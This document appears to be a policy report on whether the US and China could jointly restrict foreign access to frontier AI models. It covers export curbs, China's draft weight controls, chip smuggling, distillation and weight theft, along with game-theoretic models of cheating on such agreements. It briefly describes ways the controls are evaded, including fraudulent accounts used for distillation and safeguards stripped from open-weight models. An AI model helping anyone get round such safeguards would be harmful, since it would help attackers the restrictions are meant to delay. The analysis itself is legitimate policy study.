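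The curbs ended in stages. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos license requirement. The same day another developer, evidently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, announced that it was limiting a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both Fable and Mythos, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to regain access to Fable on July 1.

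The legal basis was weak. The department cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national. A more basic question is whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. American export law counts releasing technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that hosted access probably isn't a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

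The department's best reply is that if a rival can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, a method called distillation, then providing answers is close to giving away the technology. But in a similar case, the export rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it. The department also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department the power to control such use, which suggests that it does not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

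The episode showed that the government can stop foreign access to a hosted model within hours, but also that the tool is crude, since Americans lost access too. China would have little reason to trust a promise based on this power, because a court could strike the power down and the secretary who imposed the curbs removed them in 18 days. A lasting requirement that companies turn away foreign customers would probably need a new law.

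### China's draft rules

Reuters reported on July 7 that the Chinese commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three leading developers, to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its three unnamed sources described limits on both closed and open models that might apply only to future releases, and it was unclear whether the limits would take effect, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The Financial Times later reported a more specific plan, summarized in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, under which foreigners could still use the best models online but could no longer download their weights. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the Chinese discussions as mirroring the American curbs of June.

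The October draft confirmed that Beijing was preparing controls and, as the Financial Times had reported, it treats weights differently from online use. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. For models above any of the three thresholds, exporting the weights, source code, architecture or certain training methods would require a license. Use through websites, apps and programming interfaces would remain unrestricted, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

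According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems, and would require a license for tools that find vulnerabilities. This distinction works for specialized software but would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, which may be able to do both.

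The ministry gave misuse by non-state actors as one of its reasons, which is close to the aim Bessent announced in May. Chinese officials have put something like the narrow version into their own policy without describing it as a joint project. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the revision routine and not directed at any country.

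The only part of the package in force is a requirement, since October 16, that exporters register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, for example by licensing a model's weights to a foreign company. Registration lets the ministry gather information but doesn't by itself let it refuse a transfer, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). In late November it was still unsettled which activities count. The ministry stopped taking comments on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal on December 3.

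| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US review of covered models before release | In use, voluntary, terms secret |
| US license requirement for foreign users of Fable and Mythos | Withdrawn June 30 |
| US companies' accord on auditors and internal controls | Voluntary, first deadline December 31 |
| Chinese filing and security assessment | Binding for public services in mainland China |
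| Chinese registration before exporting listed technology | Binding since October 16, scope unsettled |
| Chinese licenses for exporting weights | Draft |

The ministry has a stronger legal basis than the Commerce Department had in June, because the catalogue rests on China's established system for controlling technology exports. Beijing would therefore find it easier to impose its side of a joint restriction. But the draft would not restrict anything foreigners can use online, whereas American officials cut off online use.

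### Why open weights are the hardest point

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can approve or monitor its users. A single such release in either country would make it pointless to restrict access to equally capable models. Developers in the other country who kept theirs closed would lose customers without protecting anyone.

Kimi K3 is an example of how quickly this can happen. Moonshot released it on July 16, about two weeks after Anthropic's customers regained access to Fable 5. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for frontend coding (writing the visible parts of websites), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). That ranking does not measure cyber abilities, so K3 may have been well behind in the area that had worried Washington. If it was not, the June curbs had gained Washington about a month.

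Anyone who has the weights still needs enough hardware to run the model. At one byte per parameter, just holding K3 in memory takes about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, though compression reduces the number. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent it.

China's draft rule leaves out technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk observes gives developers a reason to publish their next large models before the rule becomes final. The ministry has promised streamlined procedures for later open releases, including automatic licenses. If every open release gets one, the controls will restrict very little. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing's purpose for now is to show that it could stop the flow of open models. That ability would be useful to China in a negotiation, and a joint restriction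 would require using it.

The American side has a similar gap. An American developer could publish the weights of a covered model without breaking any rule in the June order, which expressly requires no permit for publication. The industry is also divided over whether openness is dangerous. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected claims in an industry letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more, and wanted stronger safety tests for both open and closed models, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

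The Biden administration considered export controls on closed models in 2024, but an industry analyst quoted in Verdict's *Will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?* doubted that they could work while developers were moving toward open models.

Mark MacCarthy, who co-wrote the proposal for the modest exchange of technical practices, proposes a way to screen open models while keeping them available. Under the plan in his Tech Policy Press article, a neutral body would write standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorized auditors would test every model against these standards, including Chinese open models, and certify those that passed. Companies that distribute models, such as cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face, would have to refuse foreign open models without a certificate. China could set up a similar system or rely on the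 American one.

This would probably work on businesses, which download models from well-known platforms and care about the law. Criminals could get an uncertified model from a foreign website or from each other. The plan would therefore have to stop dangerous models before they are published, but a duty on American platforms cannot stop a developer in Hangzhou from publishing one. Auditors would also need to test open models with their safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. MacCarthy's larger aim is for American and Chinese developers to compete for customers everywhere, so his plan suits the narrow version of a restriction but conflicts with the broad one.

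### What developers are already doing

Some Chinese developers have begun restricting their models before any final rule requires it. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Together with the American limits on Mythos, these reductions are the best example so far of parallel restriction, with developers in both countries holding back the same kind of ability though no agreement requires it.

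Alibaba's latest choice is weak evidence of pressure from Beijing, because the company had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. The cuts by Tencent and Moonshot are stronger evidence, because both companies removed abilities that some customers would have paid for, within weeks of the draft. These cuts may be less secure than closed weights, however, because a skilled user of an open model can try to train the missing abilities back in.

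Commercial pressure works against the arrangement. When the first reports of Chinese limits appeared, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) urged the United States to win over the foreign customers China might turn away, while still denying advanced capabilities to rivals.

### A worked example

Suppose that the two governments have agreed on a matched rule. A model counts as covered if, without human help and with its safeguards removed, it can break into at least five of ten simulated company networks. (The numbers and companies here are invented.)

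In a hypothetical case, an American developer finishes a model and notifies the government, which has 30 days to test it. The model breaks into six networks during testing, so the developer may not publish the weights and must keep them on servers that meet an agreed security standard. The developer may offer hosted access only to approved users.

For example, a Brazilian bank applies for access to a model to find flaws in its own software. Under the broad version of the restriction, the developer rejects the bank because it is foreign. Under the narrow version, officials check who owns the bank, which staff will use the model and which computer systems belong to the bank, then approve it to use the model only on those systems. Three weeks later, someone uses the bank's account to probe an electricity company's network. The developer suspends the account and finds that an intruder has stolen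 an employee's password. The controls stop the intruder late, and only because the model is still on the developer's servers.

Meanwhile, a Chinese developer finishes a model of about the same ability, with 1.5 trillion parameters and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. It would fall below both numerical thresholds in the October draft, which would then cover it only if it reached the global top ten. The matched rule avoids this gap because it depends on the test. But the Chinese testers give the model less time and fewer tools than the Americans gave theirs, and it breaks into only four networks, so the rule doesn't restrict it. The developer legally publishes the weights, and the intruder, who can download them, no longer needs the bank's password.

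Even if the Chinese testers had also recorded six, the intruder could still have applied to the Chinese developer under another name. To prevent that, the two governments would have to tell each other which customers they had refused and why. Some of those reasons would come from intelligence that neither government would want to share.

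## How long other countries and groups could be kept out

An outsider that every American and Chinese developer refuses to serve can still try to build its own model or copy someone else's. It can buy chips, rent them in another country, distill or steal an existing model, or wait until better methods make training affordable. A joint restriction could not close any of these routes completely, so it would only delay outsiders.

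Most of the evidence about these routes comes from China, because the United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best chips from Chinese companies. China has more money, engineers and chips than any country that a joint restriction would exclude, so others could probably achieve less than China has. But Chinese developers were trying to keep up with the frontier, which is harder than what most outsiders would attempt, since a criminal group, for example, may be satisfied with last year's abilities.

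### The chip supply chain

A few companies in a few countries make each part of a leading AI chip. Nvidia and other American firms design most of these chips. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in Taiwan, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines. The fast memory beside each processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals.

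In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear export controls, lists goods with both civilian and weapons uses, and each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield concludes that governments could build a non-proliferation system around chips. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

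Once they leave the factory, AI chips are harder to control than uranium enrichment equipment. Few ordinary businesses need enrichment equipment, but thousands use AI chips, and a chip sold last year will keep working for years whatever the two governments agree. Controlling production therefore limits how fast outsiders can acquire more chips, but does little about the chips they already have.

Almost none of the chip supply chain is in China. China's main contribution to keeping chips from others would be to stop selling its own abroad, but it is now trying to sell more of them. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government and that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. Under a joint restriction, both countries would have to give up customers like Egypt. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers would have to cooperate too, which gives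 their governments some leverage over the terms.

### Buying chips

Before November 2026, US rules required a license to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rules also required a license to ship them anywhere in the world to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

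US export licensing changes with the country's trade policy. The Trump administration has been open to selling China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but Beijing has held back to build up its own chip industry. In November, Trump suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A country or group excluded by a joint US-China restriction could hope for similar treatment if it had something to trade.

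Others smuggle chips. In the best-known American case, the Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Nvidia says it has strict compliance procedures, The Straits Times reports. The case concerns only one supply line. The best estimate of the total smuggled is Epoch AI's 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, though it is highly uncertain.

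That is only about 4 percent of the world's AI compute, so the controls did keep most chips out of China. But it is far more than one outsider needs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, a model released in January 2026 that scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 6,600 H100s, or one percent of the estimated number smuggled, could do that much computing in under a month. This calculation leaves out experiments and failed runs, which can double the compute needed.

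### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the new rule restricting remote access as a significant exception to it.

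BIS (2026) announced the rule on November 15 to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. It took effect four days later. Anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The requirement also applies to a data center that bought its chips lawfully and later takes on such customers. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

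The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which every shipment needs a license, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. These details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that BIS uses. That is roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the same assumptions as before, a customer who rented about 750 H100s, staying just under the limit, could match the training of Kimi K2.5 in seven to eight months. The customer could also rent from several data centers, because the rule adds up capacity only across linked sites, but would then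 struggle to use them all for one training run. By comparison, Scher and colleagues would require monitoring wherever anyone holds more than 16 H100s.

Enforcement will be difficult. Two months before the rule appeared, Kyle Chan of Brookings said controlling remote access would mean some monitoring of data centers across several countries, and he expected the result to be "a matter of degrees", according to a syndicated article that NDTV republished. The legal authority is also uncertain, since WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

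The rule is wrong for a joint restriction because it bars Chinese companies and admits most French or Indian ones. The two governments could keep the method and change the list of countries, but Washington would first have to decide how much US technology China could use. A test based on a company's headquarters would also do little to stop a small group, which can register a firm almost anywhere and will rarely need 750 chips.

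The same rule formally removed the American export category for model weights, which the administration had stopped enforcing in 2025. So in the autumn of 2026 the United States was giving up a way to control weights even as it tightened controls on chips. At the same time, China was drafting controls on weights and trying to sell chips.

### Distillation and the case of Kimi K3

Distillation is cheaper than training from scratch because the copier learns from the answers of a model that another developer has already paid to build. Three American security agencies say in an advisory, reported in ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, that distillation can reduce the compute, electricity and basic research a follower needs. If they are right, distillation also weakens chip controls.

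The accusations against Chinese companies have become more specific. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies, including those three. Their advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

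On July 22, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale. He described an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios also made the accusation against Moonshot over restricted Nvidia chips, which he identified as GB300s, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, pointed out that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3.

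China's commerce ministry again denied the accusations in September and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use and claimed that American companies extensively distill Chinese models, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Because the ministry defends the practice while denying the accusations, its response leaves open how much distillation Chinese companies do.

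Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable 5 had become public only 15 days before Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable. It is a weaker argument against the idea that Moonshot used Fable's answers in a late round of training, and Fable had also been available briefly before the June curbs.

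Some independent evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who found that a meaningful share of Kimi K3's answers identified the model as Claude. This suggests that its training data included text written by Claude. It does not show which Claude model wrote the text or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately, since a good deal of Claude's writing is on the internet.

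The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. One test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far each model got toward a working attack. So despite Kimi K3's fast arrival, American models kept their lead in offensive cyber, the field that had led to the June curbs.

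The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A copier can learn only from the answers it gets, and American developers try to make their models refuse requests for attacks. If so, safeguards on a hosted model protect against copying as well as misuse, and serving only approved users would make it even harder to collect millions of answers. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks in the tests, so anyone copying its abilities would face fewer refusals.

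### Stealing the weights

An outsider who steals a model gets all its abilities, including those its developer trained it not to use. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, and that the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. Companies may have improved their security since then, but Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target AI models and source code.

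Estimates of how long a restriction would last therefore all assume that the weights stay secret.

### Waiting for training to become cheaper

Even an outsider who steals nothing can eventually afford to train a model that only the richest companies could train before. Every year, better algorithms, better data and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability.

Suppose that a capability costs C to train today and that the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C divided by g to the power t. An outsider with a budget of B can afford it when those two amounts are equal, which gives

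t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the capability costs $1 billion today and the outsider has $20 million, the cost must fall by a factor of 50. That takes about 3.6 years if g is 3, 2.2 years if g is 6 and 1.0 year if g is 60. The table adds a richer and a poorer outsider.

| Outsider's budget | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
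| $20 million | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

These figures are illustrative. The three values of g represent slow, fast and very fast progress, and the budgets are invented. The formula also assumes that the outsider can buy chips at the normal price, hire people who know how to use them, and learn about new methods as soon as anyone else.

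The value of g is hard to establish. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on an index of general ability and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about one eleventh of the compute. Taken at face value, these figures imply a g of well over 100. But Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and OpenAI may not have been trying to reach that score with as little compute as possible. If Moonshot also learned from American models' answers, as Anthropic alleges, part of the reduction in compute came from copying. The compute needed by an outsider without access to those answers would fall more slowly.

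Chip controls have less effect in this model than one might expect. If smuggling doubles the price an outsider pays for chips, its budget buys half as many, and the delay grows by about seven and a half months at g = 3 but only two months at g = 60. Scher and colleagues see the same problem for a pacing agreement. Their draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers make more capable models without more compute.

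Secrecy about methods could delay outsiders more. They benefit from falling costs largely because developers publish papers and models and researchers change jobs. If American and Chinese developers stopped publishing, outsiders would have to rediscover each improvement, so g would be lower for them even if it stayed high inside the two countries. Lowering g from 6 to 3 would delay the outsider with $20 million by about another 1.4 years, as much as cutting its budget by more than 90 percent.

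China has already drafted a rule that would require licenses to export certain training methods. But a method can be a single idea that someone remembers, which is much harder to control than a shipment of servers. Secrecy would also keep the methods from universities that study how to make models safe.

### The measured lag

Outsiders can currently download open-weight models, so they do not have to wait for training to become cheap. On May 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It had earlier measured a lag of three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap widened slightly after October 2025.

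The gap has narrowed in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap also varies by task. For example, open models trail by about seven months on a test of whether models understand photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

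These lags are much shorter than most of the delays in the table because well-funded companies, most of them Chinese, train the leading open models and give them away. A group with $1 million therefore gets the result of a budget far larger than its own. A joint restriction would stop such releases of future models, and the delay would then depend on how soon somebody outside the two countries could train an equivalent one.

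Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would need "a couple of years". They were writing about a halt, but a third country trying to reach a fixed level of ability has the same distance to cover even if the leaders keep advancing. The estimate of a couple of years is a judgment, but it falls within the range that the formula gives for an outsider with $20 million.

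The delay would apply only to models better than those already public. Kimi K3 is permanently available, so an outsider can build on it instead of starting from nothing.

### A state, a company and a small group

Denial would probably delay a wealthy state such as France or India by a year or two for any particular capability. Such a state can pay for training, and it may already have enough chips. One percent of the world's AI compute is about 170,000 H100s, many times what is needed to train a model like Kimi K2.5. But it cannot keep up as frontier models improve, and a cutoff of new chips would hurt it more each year. States are also the outsiders most capable of stealing model weights, and a theft could end the delay at any time.

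A company is easier to keep out because licensing rules affect it more than they affect an intelligence service. It buys from known suppliers, its ownership is usually on record, and it can lose a lot through sanctions. The formula suggests that a company with tens of millions of dollars could be kept out for one to four years, or less if it can distill a better model without being caught. This estimate would no longer hold if the company's government paid for the training.

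The delay is hardest to estimate for a small criminal or terrorist group. Such a group will almost never train a frontier model itself, so the last row of the table matters less than what others do. The group is kept out only until someone leaks a model or a company outside the agreement publishes one. This is a serious problem for the narrow version of a joint restriction, which would leave other states and their companies free to buy chips and publish what they train, because criminals could use a French open-weight model just as easily as a Chinese one.

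The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. If criminals had to wait two years for a model that can break into a bank, instead of four to seven months, the bank would have well over a year more to find and repair the same flaws. But it would need a comparable model to do so, and a bank outside the United States and China would not get access to one under the broad version.

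## The bargain between a leader and a follower

An outsider needs only one supplier, so neither country achieves much by turning customers away on its own. If both countries fear what outsiders might do with AI, each has a reason to restrict access to it, provided the other does the same.

The United States and China also each have a reason to cheat. Once one stops selling to outsiders, the other becomes their only supplier and can charge them more than it could while the two were competing, so a government can gain more by breaking a restriction when it is working well.

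### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theorists model this situation as a repeated game, in which two players face the same choice many times. In each period, say three months, each government either keeps the agreement or cheats by secretly breaking it. Its payoff for the period is R if both keep the agreement, T if it cheats alone, and P if both cheat. Its payoff is lowest if it keeps the agreement while the other cheats.

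If T is larger than R and R is larger than P, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating, but in any single period each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Repetition can change this, because a government that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation later.

Suppose each government restrains itself until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then never restrains itself again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Let k be the detection delay, in periods. A government that never cheats gets R in every period, which adds up to

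R / (1 − d)

A government that starts cheating gets T for k periods and P from then on, which adds up to

T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + P d^k / (1 − d)

Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side is a government's gain per period from cheating, divided by the drop in its payoff once the other side finds out. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, it equals 2/4, or 0.50. In that case, d must be at least 0.50 if discovery takes one period and at least 0.84 if it takes four, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.50. If T is 9 instead, the right-hand side rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

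| Lowest d at which restraint pays | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| T = 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, so the numbers only show how much each change matters. For example, for a government with a d of 0.9, restraint is still the better choice with a detection delay of up to six periods if T is 5, but only up to two if T is 9.

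The value of d depends on both patience and how likely the agreement is to last into the next period. Even a patient president will have a low d if he expects his successor to cancel the deal.

The condition has to hold for both governments, and their numbers may differ. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China favors AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. It says American courts would hold US companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure its own members ignored them. The institute's analogies to Germany after the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet Union are weak evidence about Chinese intentions on AI. But k may well be longer for Chinese cheating, since American companies face a free press and independent courts. Even if China had no plan to cheat, Washington would need a way to shorten that delay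 before it could rely on the deal.

### When the game is a stag hunt

If R is larger than T, a government prefers restraint as long as the other side restrains itself. The game is then a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Because T − R is negative, the condition above holds for any d and any detection delay.

A stag hunt can still end with both governments cheating, because a government that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too. Suppose a government gets 3 if both restrain themselves (R), 2 if it alone cheats (T), 1 if both cheat (P), and 0 if it alone restrains itself. Restraint is then the better choice only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to restrain itself. The two sides would therefore need evidence of each other's restraint more than they would need punishments.

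AI could produce a stag hunt if building it in secret endangered the country that built it. Suppose cheating is worth 5 but carries a risk of a disaster that would leave the cheater with nothing. The expected value of cheating falls below R = 3 once the risk exceeds 40 percent. If cheating is worth 9, the risk has to exceed two thirds.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that the US and China face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, where each side does best to hold back if the other does too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. It ranks the outcomes for each country, from best to worst, as both holding back, racing alone, both racing, and holding back alone.

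*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that governments care more about relative power than about losing control of their own AI. The paper argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times the rival's capability, so a country that pauses alone to make its AI safer always loses.

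American politicians mostly talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A serious accident could change such views.

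*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) gives a different reason for seeing a stag hunt. One person's use of a model does not stop another from using it, so both countries can benefit from the same technology. This is true of medicine and ordinary business software, but less so of a military advantage, which is valuable because the rival lacks it.

### The temptation to sell

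The temptation to serve outsiders is mainly commercial. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Trump administration's priority is to export the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data storage and models. A government that broke a joint restriction would gain customers for all of these. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights earns nothing from the download, but it gains influence over what others build. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now built on a Chinese base model, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

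The United States has already loosened one security restriction for commercial gain. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The terms include a 25 percent payment to the US Treasury on each shipment (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*).

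But this kind of cheating is hard to hide. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the other government finds out when everyone else does, and a company selling hosted access has to tell customers about it. Only a private sale, for example to one foreign intelligence service, could stay secret for long, so k would be short for most sales.

The punishment is also easy to carry out, because the other country only has to reopen its own sales. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so the two governments would soon face the same choice again, as in the repeated game. A joint restriction could therefore survive some commercial temptation even if neither government was especially patient. It would still need a rule about companies, because a government could claim that a developer had acted without permission.

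### The temptation to race

Secretly racing ahead would violate a pacing agreement, but not a joint restriction that limits only access. It would still matter to the restriction, because a government that expects to dominate its rival within a year has little reason to protect their cooperation beyond that year.

Cheating here could bring a military or political advantage over the other country, so T may be far larger than any sales revenue. A training run also has no customers who could reveal it, so k is probably longer. With T = 5 and discovery after one period, d must be at least 0.50, but with T = 9 and discovery after four periods, it must be at least 0.93.

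The repeated game may understate this danger because it assumes the other government can always retaliate. A government that cheated and got far enough ahead could make retaliation useless. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore suggests comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chances of winning the race.

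*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the time available to respond if a follower secretly breaks a pause. The follower is six months behind the leader when both countries pause. If it resumed immediately, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two.

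The less time there is to respond to cheating, the more monitoring the agreement needs, and monitoring costs money. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both countries show restraint, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't discovered in time, and 1.0 if both race. At first, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable. By month 19, however, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32.

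These figures are illustrative, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of some values behind the payoffs. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the waiting leader, but after restarting, the leader would still reach the last stage of development first. A government would have less reason to cheat if a temporary lead brought no military advantage.

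### The price of second place

So far, both countries have had the same payoffs. A follower may value mutual restraint less, because the deal may require it to accept its rival's lead. If it values restraint at 2 instead of 3, with T = 5 and P = 1, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 0.50 to 0.75, which weakens the agreement as much as raising T from 5 to 9 did.

Chinese distrust of arms control adds to this problem. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the Chinese think the United States used arms control to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. When an American columnist in Beijing mentioned US-Soviet nuclear cooperation, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026).

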